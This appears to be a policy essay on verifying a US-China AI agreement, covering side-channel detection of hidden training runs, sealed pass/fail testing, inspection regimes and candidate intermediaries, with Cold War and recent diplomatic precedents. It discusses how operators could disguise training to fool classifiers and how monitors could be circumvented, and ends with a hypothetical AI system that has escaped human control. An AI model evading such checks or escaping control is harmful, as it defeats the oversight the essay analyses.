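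*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports a similar contest. Its classifier recognised undisguised training at least 94 per cent of the time. The rate fell to between 30 and 74 per cent when the operator used a lighter training method, which adjusts only a small add-on to the model, and mixed it with ordinary inference. A rule based on the brief dip in power at each model update raised the rate to at least 90 per cent. An operator who knew the rule might find another disguise, so inspectors would have to keep improving their methods after the agreement was signed.

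### Inspectors and machines that answer yes or no

The most direct approach is on-site inspection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require members to accept continuous on-site checks of how chips are used, with a treaty body coordinating re-runs of the computations. Where the checks could not give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off and inspectors would confirm that they stayed off. It seems very unlikely that either government would accept this today. Even a host that accepts inspectors can restrict what they see, as the Soviet Union did when it made American seismologists switch off their instruments during its nuclear tests.

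Testing a model before release poses a greater security problem, because the model's weights are most of what a rival would want to steal. Baker and colleagues describe running the test on a small cluster of computers that both sides can trust and that outputs only "pass" or "fail". The inspectors supply and guard the computers, so they know that the test ran properly, while the company guards the doors and cables, so it knows what left the room.

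A hundred pass-or-fail answers contain at most 100 bits of information, while the weights of a large model take up trillions of bits. But even one answer can be sensitive. If a model fails a test for helping to design a pathogen, a rival who sees the result learns that the model can help design one.

Some chips can already do part of this work through confidential computing. Both sides send in encrypted material, and the chip decrypts it only for a program that both have read beforehand. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit group. Baker and colleagues doubt that present chips could withstand a determined government, since researchers with small budgets have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies. They expect that both the chip features and the separate monitoring devices could be circumvented until there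 is substantial progress. Replacing four million H100s with safer chips would cost about $120 billion.

Whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary spying need no new technology. A hidden training run on thousands of chips would probably involve many people, any of whom might talk. But an engineer who reported a secret project to a foreign inspector could face prison in either country, so these methods would work better if each government first made such reports legal.

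### Where the rivals could inspect each other

A third party isn't always the best choice to verify an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's compliance with arms control agreements without one, although, as Baker and colleagues note, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks agreements among many countries. American and Chinese inspectors would have strong reasons to be thorough and the knowledge to recognise deception. If one side obstructed inspections, the other could also do the same in return.

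Mutual inspection works best for limits on training, because inspectors can count chips, read power meters and watch loading docks while learning relatively little about how a model works. The two countries would still need help compiling an inventory of chips, because many of the records belong to companies in Taiwan and South Korea. China also makes its own AI chips, and those records are in China, so an inventory that covered only foreign suppliers would miss the chips that would worry Washington most.

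Pre-release testing gives more reason to bring in an outsider. A rival's inspectors would be best placed to exploit what they saw, and the test questions may be dangerous. A third party could run the sealed cluster and keep the questions secret from both developers, though it would attract spies just as a confidential mediator would.

An outsider would also be useful when the evidence is unclear. If inspectors made 1,000 checks a year and 1 per cent gave a false alarm, they would find ten apparent violations a year even if everyone complied. If the accuser were a rival, each of these could become a diplomatic quarrel. A small technical panel could ask for an explanation first, then for a closer look, and tell the governments only about cases it couldn't resolve. Both sides would have to trust the panel's members, and neither Baker and colleagues nor Koopmanschap and Barten try to settle who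 they might be.

Neither arrangement looks workable for the military commitment, because the two countries' armed forces would be no more willing to show their weapons software to a body in Geneva than to each other.

### The Korean commission

The United States and China have taken part in an agreement with outside checks before. The Korean armistice of July 1953 prohibited both sides from bringing in additional troops and weapons, though they could replace worn-out equipment piece for piece, and it assigned a Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission to check compliance. The American-led United Nations Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland, and the North Korean and Chinese commanders nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. The armistice counted a country as neutral if its combat forces had not fought in Korea, so two Soviet allies qualified.

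The commission had inspection teams at five ports of entry in the North and five in the South, and mobile teams to investigate suspected violations elsewhere. Half of each team's officers came from Switzerland and Sweden, and half from Poland and Czechoslovakia. When the two halves disagreed about whether to inspect something or what they had found, nobody could break the tie. The Swiss and Swedes complained that the Poles and Czechoslovaks blocked effective inspection in the North. Supplies could also enter the North across the Chinese border, away from the agreed ports.

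The United Nations Command suspended the inspections in the South at the end of May 1956, and the teams withdrew to the demilitarised zone in June. A year later the Command announced it would no longer observe the ban on new weapons, and American nuclear weapons arrived in South Korea in early 1958. The failure of inspection in the North was a real grievance, but also convenient for a government that wanted to modernise its forces.

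A balanced pair of intermediaries may work well when each advises the government it is close to, because the two advisers don't have to agree with each other, as inspectors do. An AI commission with two members friendly to Washington and two friendly to Beijing would need a fifth member whom both governments accepted, or a rule that any member could order an inspection and publish the findings. The Korean inspectors' list of ports had the same weakness as a list of declared data centres, since anyone who wanted to cheat could use places that weren't on it.

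### Georgia, Russia and the order of events

Russia needed Georgia's consent to join the World Trade Organization, but the two countries had fought a war in 2008 and had no diplomatic relations. They also disagreed about who should control customs in Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two regions that had broken away from Georgia with Russian support. Switzerland brokered an agreement, which Russia and Georgia signed in Geneva in November 2011.

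The text avoided the question of sovereignty by describing three trade corridors with map coordinates instead of naming borders. Cargo would carry electronic seals, and a private company under contract to Switzerland would monitor the goods entering and leaving each corridor. The company's staff would work in Russia and in undisputed Georgian territory, so they would not have to enter the breakaway regions. An AI agreement could similarly have inspectors count chips and kilowatts without requiring the two governments to agree on what "super intelligence" means.

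Russia joined the trade organisation in August 2012. Georgia did not sign a contract with the chosen Swiss inspection firm, SGS, until December 2017, and Russia signed in May 2018. The monitoring does not appear to have started. Georgia lost its main means of pressing for the checks once Russia was a member. If the United States relaxed chip controls in exchange for inspections in China, it would be wise to have the inspectors at work before the chips were shipped.

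### Britain, Norway and the mock warhead

Britain and Norway began working in 2007 on a problem much like testing a secret AI model. A country that agrees to dismantle a nuclear warhead has to convince others that the object in front of them is a warhead without revealing its design. Showing the design to Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, could also have violated the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

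British and Norwegian scientists together built an information barrier, a device that measured the radiation from a closed container and compared the result with agreed criteria for weapons plutonium. It then lit a green or red lamp without showing anyone the measurement. In a 2009 exercise the countries exchanged roles, with Norway playing a nuclear power and Britain sending the inspectors. A cobalt source stood in for the plutonium, so neither side risked revealing a real secret while they learned how to manage visits, seals and disputes over access.

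Building the device together addressed only part of the trust problem. The inspectors could still worry that the host had rigged the lamp to show green, and the host could worry that the device was secretly recording. One remedy is to make several identical devices and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart. Baker and colleagues propose a similar method for the sensors that would monitor AI chips.

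A green lamp also shows only that the container holds the right kind of plutonium. To know that it holds a warhead, and that the same warhead later reaches the dismantling hall, inspectors need an unbroken record of where it has been. Similarly, a "pass" on an AI safety test is of little use unless someone can confirm that the company released the model it tested and not a later version.

No disarmament treaty has yet relied on the British and Norwegian research. That research started with a mock weapon, and the United States and China could similarly start with an AI model that anyone can download. Their engineers could build a sealed test machine together, load the public model, and spend a few months trying to make the machine give a false "pass".

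## Which other intermediaries both governments might accept

The United States and China have trusted third countries to carry sensitive messages before. Between 1969 and 1971, when Washington and Beijing had no diplomatic relations, Pakistan and Romania carried messages between President Richard Nixon and the Chinese premier, Zhou Enlai. The exchange led to a secret visit to Beijing by Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger in July 1971, and to Nixon's own visit the following February.

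### How the messages reached Beijing

On 1 February 1969, days after taking office, Nixon told Kissinger to find a way of reaching the Chinese. American and Chinese diplomats had already been meeting in Warsaw for years, and their meeting in January 1970 was the 135th. Winston Lord, Kissinger's assistant, was therefore exaggerating slightly when he recalled, in a diplomatic oral history published by ADST, that the two countries could communicate only through third parties. But too many officials knew about the Warsaw talks, and Nixon wanted a channel that bypassed his own State Department.

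The main idea came from the Warsaw talks, where the Americans suggested sending an envoy to Beijing. The Chinese agreed on 20 February 1970 to receive one, but they called off the next meetings after the United States invaded Cambodia that spring. The intermediaries therefore had to revive a proposal the two governments had already discussed face to face.

Kissinger tried several routes to Beijing, and the State Department's summary of its records lists Norway, France, Romania, Poland and Pakistan. He also used private acquaintances, with less success. *Who Invited Whom?* (Rodman, 1971), a White House chronology with the original messages attached, includes Kissinger's account of one of them, Ernst Winters, a professor working for UNESCO in Paris. In April 1970, Winters had lunch at the Chinese embassy with a group that included a chauffeur and a switchboard operator, who in a sense ran the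 embassy during the Cultural Revolution. The ambassador was there but said little. Kissinger sent Winters back with a message but had heard nothing more by the time he reported to Nixon.

Pakistan could carry messages between the top leaders of both countries. On 25 October 1970 Nixon asked Yahya Khan, Pakistan's military ruler, to tell the Chinese that he would send someone to Beijing secretly. Zhou took three days to answer, and said that the reply also came from Mao Zedong and his deputy, Lin Biao. He added that the Americans had sent messages through various people before, but this was the first to come "from a Head, through a Head, to a Head". Pakistan's ambassador dictated the reply in Kissinger's office on 9 December.

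Nixon had made the same offer to Romania's leader, Nicolae Ceaușescu, a day after he spoke to Yahya. China's answer through Romania arrived on 11 January 1971 and was almost identical to its answer through Pakistan, which Kissinger took as confirmation that the earlier answer was genuine. A second messenger can be useful even without new information, because two messengers are unlikely to garble a message in the same way. Romania also passed on a remark by Zhou that Nixon himself would be welcome in Beijing, which according to Rodman was the first Chinese mention of a presidential visit.

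The Pakistani channel was slow, as the dates given by Rodman and Burr (2002) show.

| Message | Sent | Received | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nixon proposes talks to arrange a high-level meeting | 16 December 1970 | 5 January 1971 | 20 |
| Zhou offers to receive an envoy or Nixon | 21 April 1971 | 27 April | 6 |
| Nixon agrees to come | 10 May | 17 May | 7 |
| Washington gives notice of an announcement on missile talks | 20 May | 22 May | 2 |
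| Zhou welcomes Kissinger and Nixon | 29 May | 2 June | 4 |

A go-between today would have faster equipment, but someone would still have to read each message, check that it was genuine and find the right official to receive it. That delay is acceptable when arranging a summit, but it could be far too long for a warning about an AI system that is still running.

Vague wording also caused confusion. Yahya told Nixon that when he had once passed on an American wish for secret links, the Chinese had asked whether this meant a hotline like the one between Washington and Moscow. Nixon explained that he wanted to send ambassadors. A messenger passing on an alert about an AI "incident" could easily cause the same confusion, because neither government has defined the term.

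In July 1971 Kissinger pretended to be ill in Pakistan and flew to Beijing on Yahya's plane. After that the two governments hardly needed Pakistan. According to the State Department's *Documents on China, 1969–1972*, an American military attaché met the Chinese ambassador in Paris on 21 July, ten days after Kissinger left Beijing, and Kissinger went to Paris himself on 26 July.

### Why they chose a friend of both

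None of the five countries in the State Department's summary was neutral. Norway and France were American allies, Romania and Poland belonged to the Soviet bloc, and Pakistan had a defence pact with the United States and close ties to China. Switzerland and Sweden were neutral and had maintained embassies in Beijing since 1950. According to Lord, the Americans settled on Pakistan because it was a friend to both sides and, unlike Romania, posed no risk of Soviet involvement. Zhou similarly said that China considered the message important because the United States knew Pakistan was a great friend of China.

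Pakistan's friendship with both governments gave Yahya access to Zhou and Nixon, and neither would lightly embarrass him. Whether he was impartial mattered much less, because he was mostly carrying offers. If Zhou said an envoy would be welcome, the Americans could check this by sending one.

Pakistan was less reliable when it described what the Chinese thought. Early in 1970 its ambassador reported that Chinese leaders no longer saw the Vietnam War as a problem between China and the United States. Within months the invasion of Cambodia, an extension of that war, had stopped the Warsaw talks. The report may have been accurate at the time, but it was a poor guide to what Beijing would tolerate.

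Both messengers wanted something in return. *Peace for Atoms* (Gheorghe, 2018) shows that Ceaușescu used his help with China to get nuclear technology from the United States. He received a research reactor and enough highly enriched uranium for almost two bombs, the only deal of its kind between Washington and a Soviet ally. Some American officials suspected he wanted to keep the option of building a weapon, but supported the deal anyway.

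Pakistan's reward is harder to separate from Nixon's other reasons for supporting it. In March 1971 Yahya began a violent crackdown in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. *Superpower Relations, Backchannels, and the Subcontinent* (Nichter and Moss, 2010) describes the crackdown as part of an upheaval that drove an unprecedented number of refugees into India. American diplomats in the region protested against US policy, but Nixon and Kissinger ignored them while pursuing the opening to China.

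A country that carried messages about AI might reasonably ask for advanced chips in return. If Washington agreed, it could spread the technology the talks were meant to make safer, much as it did with Romania's reactor.

The intermediaries also had an unusually easy task. Both governments feared the Soviet Union, which had fought China on their border in 1969, and wanted contact. Gheorghe thinks historians have underrated Romania's part, and the January message supports that view, but the intermediaries did not have to persuade either government to accept a limit on something valuable.

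### Who has carried messages since 2025

Washington chose Pakistan again in the Iran war, for similar reasons. AFP's *Why is Pakistan involved in a US-Iran peace deal?* reports that Pakistan confirmed in March 2026 that it was relaying messages between the two sides. In April it announced a ceasefire and hosted American and Iranian delegations, but they failed to agree. It announced a deal in June. Pakistan's army chief, Asim Munir, is on good terms with Trump and already knew commanders in Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

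China approved of Pakistan as a mediator between the United States and Iran. The Chinese foreign minister praised Pakistan's efforts in June, according to Dunya News' *China reaffirms support for Pakistan's mediation efforts in Iran-US peace process* (2026). A month later, Pakistan Today's *Pakistan explores renewed US-Iran talks path* (2026) reported that Pakistan was looking for a way to restart the talks after a push backed by China.

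Qatar also mediates in the US-Iran war, and *US envoy pushes for 'timeout', credits Qatar, Pakistan* (Hilotin, 2026) reports an American envoy's praise for both countries. At the start of November, Iranian negotiators spent at least three days with Qatari mediators in Doha, according to *Iran, Qatari mediators hold third day of talks to end US-Iran war* (Reuters, 2026). But *Mediator Qatar says efforts ongoing to revive US-Iran talks* (Naharnet, 2026) reported that by 1 December the process had been stuck for months, mainly over the Strait of Hormuz. Qatar and Pakistan, both well-connected mediators, had helped to get a ceasefire and a memorandum but not a settlement.

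The United States and China have served as intermediaries themselves. In 2025 Trump claimed credit for a truce between India and Pakistan, though India denies that he mediated. That year the United States and China both worked to resolve the border conflict between Thailand and Cambodia, and China brought the foreign ministers of Pakistan and Afghanistan together in Beijing.

China is much less willing to accept outside involvement in its own disputes. It refused to take part in the arbitration that the Philippines brought over the South China Sea, and rejected the ruling in 2016. When Trump offered in 2020 to mediate in China's border dispute with India, Beijing said there was no need for a third party. Its praise for Pakistan's work with Iran is therefore weak evidence that it would accept Pakistan, or anyone else, as an intermediary in talks about Chinese AI.

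### What each government says about outsiders

Neither government appears to have publicly invited a third party into the AI dialogue or ruled out a particular one. Their conflicting statements about global rules are the best available clue to which intermediaries they might accept.

At the summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi had called in July for shared governance rules and technical standards. The United States had already taken its position in September 2025, when Kratsios told the UN Security Council that it totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

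Taken literally, the American statements exclude a regulator but not a host or a messenger. They may also allow some kinds of checking. In the same week as Kratsios's speech, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he wanted to use AI to verify the ban on biological weapons, and that he hoped the UN could play a constructive role. The proposal was one passage in a long speech, and it concerned foreign laboratories at least as much as American ones. Still, an intermediary would do better in Washington if it offered a narrow technical service rather than "governance".

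China gives up little by supporting the UN, since the UN's work on AI has so far not required it to open a laboratory or data centre to inspectors. China also has many friends among the developing countries that make up most of the UN's members. In 2025 it proposed a separate World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. Even if China sincerely wants more countries to help write the rules, it might still refuse to let any of them examine its models.

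### Four tests for a candidate

A candidate needs access to both countries' leaders, enough technical competence for the job, some independence from American and Chinese chips and money, and a record of withstanding pressure. The ratings below are rough judgements.

| Candidate | Access to both leaders | Technical competence | Independence from chips and money | Conduct under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
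| Singapore | Good | Good | Weak | Good |
| Qatar | Better in Washington | Weak | Weak | Good |
| United Arab Emirates | Good | Good | Very weak | Has yielded to Washington |
| Pakistan | Good | Weak | Weak | Mixed |
| Britain | Better in Washington | Very good | Weak | Has yielded to Washington |
| France | Fair | Good | Fair | Mixed |
| United Nations | Fair | Fair | Good | Limited by both vetoes |

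Pakistan in 1971 would have failed two of these tests, because it had no technical expertise to offer and took aid from both sides. Neither weakness mattered much when its job was to carry letters. An intermediary needs more independence if it has to judge whether one side has broken a promise, and it needs technical competence if it has to write a definition.

### Singapore

Singapore has already got American and Chinese experts to agree on a text about AI safety. In April 2025 it hosted a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The resulting *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) sorts research into three groups: assessing a system's risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling them after release. It also identifies work that rivals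 could share to their mutual benefit without giving away much of an advantage.

The document lists research questions and commits no government to anything. But a scale for grading AI incidents would require, in large part, sorting problems into categories that both sides accept. An official from Singapore's technology regulator also helped write the document.

Singapore has an AI safety institute, helps run joint testing exercises with other countries' institutes, and published guidance on governing AI agents in January 2026. In 2023 it compared its testing framework with the American government's, item by item. If it did the same with China's rules, it could show officials where the American and Chinese systems already call for similar evidence from developers.

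Singapore also has long experience as a host. Xi met Taiwan's president there in 2015, and Trump met North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, there in 2018. It also hosts the Shangri-La Dialogue, an annual conference for defence ministers, but a shared venue doesn't guarantee talks. In 2023 the Chinese minister shook his American counterpart's hand there but refused a meeting.

Singapore has resisted pressure from China. In November 2016, after Singapore had supported international law in the South China Sea dispute, Hong Kong seized nine Singaporean armoured vehicles on their way home from training in Taiwan. Hong Kong returned them two months later, and Singapore did not change its position.

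The main objection to Singapore is its place in the chip trade. It belongs to Pax Silica, the American-led supply group, and its state investment fund GIC has put money into Anthropic. Companies billed in Singapore account for a large share of Nvidia's sales, and in 2025 Singapore prosecutors charged three men over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. Washington could suspect Singapore of letting chips through to China, while Beijing could see it as part of the system that keeps them out. Singapore would therefore be a poor choice to count chips, but its role in the trade matters much less if its task is to define what counts as an incident.

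### Qatar and the United Arab Emirates

Qatar is one of the world's busiest mediators, and its strongest qualification is its willingness to stop mediating. In November 2024 it suspended its work between Israel and Hamas, saying it would resume when both showed they were serious. It later resumed, and a ceasefire followed in January 2025. The suspension may not have caused the agreement, because other things changed in those two months, including a truce between Israel and Hamas's ally Hezbollah in Lebanon. But it shows that at least one mediator will walk out, which the theory of confidential mediation requires and which Kydd doubted a mediator seeking peace would do.

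Qatar has also carried on under severe pressure. Four Arab states cut it off from 2017 to 2021, and it refused their list of demands. In September 2025 Israel bombed Hamas negotiators in Doha, and Qatar resumed mediating within weeks.

The disputes Qatar has mediated have all been about wars, prisoners and hostages, and it has few people who could assess a frontier model. It hosts the largest American air base in the Middle East, and its sovereign fund has invested in Anthropic. China buys Qatari gas under contracts that last 27 years, so Qatar has a reason to keep both countries happy. That may be enough for it to carry messages between them, but it would be in an uncomfortable position if it had to check compliance and accuse one of them of a violation.

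The United Arab Emirates has far more technical ability, and its research institutes build their own AI models. It has also repeatedly mediated between two hostile governments, arranging exchanges of thousands of Russian and Ukrainian prisoners. In early 2026 it hosted talks between Russia, Ukraine and the United States in Abu Dhabi.

The way the United Arab Emirates got its chips weakens its case as an intermediary. G42, the country's leading AI company, used to work closely with Chinese firms. Under American pressure it removed Chinese equipment and sold Chinese investments, and in 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. Abu Dhabi is now building one of the world's largest AI data centres with American partners, and the project depends on American export licences. MGX, an Emirati fund, has invested in OpenAI and xAI.

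China has already watched the Emirates choose between the two powers on AI, under the kind of pressure an intermediary would face. The United States could apply that pressure again by delaying a shipment. The Emirates could still host a meeting, but China would have little reason to show its secrets to a country whose largest technology project needs American permission.

### Pakistan

The strongest argument for Pakistan is that it has carried messages between the United States and China before, and that both supported its mediation with Iran in 2026. It is also one of the few countries whose leaders can get a hearing in both capitals.

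Pakistan would be more useful as an intermediary during a break in relations than in the present talks. If China stopped answering the Americans, as it has stopped military talks in the past, Munir could probably still see someone senior in Beijing and call someone senior in Washington. Pakistan's lack of a frontier AI industry would hardly matter, because he would be carrying a short political message.

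Pakistan's main disqualification is its dependence on China, which supplied about four-fifths of the weapons Pakistan imported between 2020 and 2024. American officials might trust Pakistan to relay a Chinese assurance accurately, but they would have little reason to trust its judgment that the assurance was true.

Pakistan's other commitments are also a problem. It has a defence agreement with Saudi Arabia, and Pakistan Today reported that attacks on Saudi Arabia by Yemen's Iran-backed Houthi movement were complicating Pakistan's role in the Iran talks. Yahya's channel survived Pakistan's civil war only because Nixon was willing to overlook how Yahya was fighting it.

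### Britain

Britain understands frontier models at least as well as any other candidate. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has more than 100 technical staff and tests leading American models, some before release. Britain also hosted the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, where it included China despite critics' objections and persuaded both the United States and China to sign the declaration.

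Britain will have another opportunity when it takes over the presidency of the G20 in 2027. On 30 November the prime minister's office announced that Andy Burnham would use the presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The part on human oversight is close to what Trump and Xi have each said about human control. The United States is most likely to resist independent checks, so Britain would have a better chance of success if governments could sign the parts separately.

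China's strongest reason to refuse Britain as an intermediary is how Britain has responded to American pressure. In January 2020 Britain decided to allow the Chinese company Huawei a limited part in its mobile networks. The first Trump administration objected and tightened sanctions on Huawei's chip supply. In July Britain reversed its decision and ordered operators to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. British officials argued that the sanctions had changed the security risk, which was probably true, but it also meant that the United States had been able to change Britain's decision.

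Britain also shares intelligence with the United States more closely than almost any other country. A Chinese developer that gave the institute an unreleased model would have to assume that American agencies might learn about it. And the institute relies largely on the goodwill of American companies for access to models, so it can't easily offend them.

Even without access to Chinese secrets, the institute could publish test methods for Chinese laboratories to run themselves, or try to break a sealed testing machine before anyone relies on it. It could also tell Washington whether a technical explanation from China was plausible. In that role, Britain would be more an adviser to the United States than a mediator between the two governments, as Macmillan was on the test ban.

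### France

American and Chinese officials moved their secret contacts to Paris once they no longer needed Pakistan. France had recognised the government in Beijing in 1964, fifteen years before the United States did, and French officials helped keep Kissinger's visits quiet. France can offer the same discretion today. It also has serious AI researchers and a frontier developer, Mistral.

France is more independent of Washington than Britain is, and opposed the 2003 invasion of Iraq despite American anger. It has been less firm with Beijing. After France sold warships and fighter aircraft to Taiwan, China closed a French consulate and shut French companies out of contracts, and in 1994 France promised to stop such sales. Neither government is likely to consider France fairer than a mediator that has always disappointed the same side, though others might, because France has disappointed both.

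France's recent work on AI has appealed more to China than to the United States. China signed the 2025 Paris summit's declaration, but the United States did not. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026, but neither the American nor the Chinese government did. The signatories committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, though The Next Web reported that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

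The main objection to France as an intermediary is that it helps make the European Union's AI law, under which American companies can face large fines. Trump's officials would probably see a French proposal for shared standards as European regulation in another form. France also has its own AI company, Mistral, so a French official who learned how American models fail would be learning about Mistral's competitors. A private meeting in Paris would avoid most of these objections, as long as France did not try to set the agenda.

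### The United Nations

The UN has the widest membership and no commercial interest in selling chips. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed to set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue among governments. The dialogue's first session is planned for Geneva in July 2026 and its second for New York in 2027. The panel has American and Chinese members, who serve in a personal capacity, and its job is to summarise evidence, not to make rules.

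In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to two. China voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel a serious overreach. The United States is very unlikely to accept a UN body that inspects laboratories if it won't accept one that writes summaries.

On 23 November, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, went further and called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. His proposal is closer to China's language about shared rules than to anything the Trump administration has said. His term ends on 31 December, so someone else will have to pursue it.

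The UN secretary-general is one of the few officials whose appointment both the United States and China can block, since each has a veto in the Security Council, so whoever holds the post is someone neither government was determined to stop. The secretary-general can also offer good offices without a vote in the General Assembly. During the Cuban missile crisis, U Thant, then secretary-general, publicly asked Khrushchev to keep Soviet ships away from the American blockade and asked Kennedy to avoid a confrontation with them. Both agreed, and each could say he was responding to the UN rather than to the other. U Thant did not achieve this alone, since Kennedy's advisers had encouraged the appeal.

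An AI crisis could call for something similar. If an AI system had escaped human control and each government suspected the other, a secretary-general could ask both to preserve their logs and not retaliate for 48 hours. The request would need no inspectors or new organisation. It would work only if someone in the secretary-general's office understood the incident well enough to know what to ask for. The scientific panel that the United States voted against would be an obvious place to find that person.
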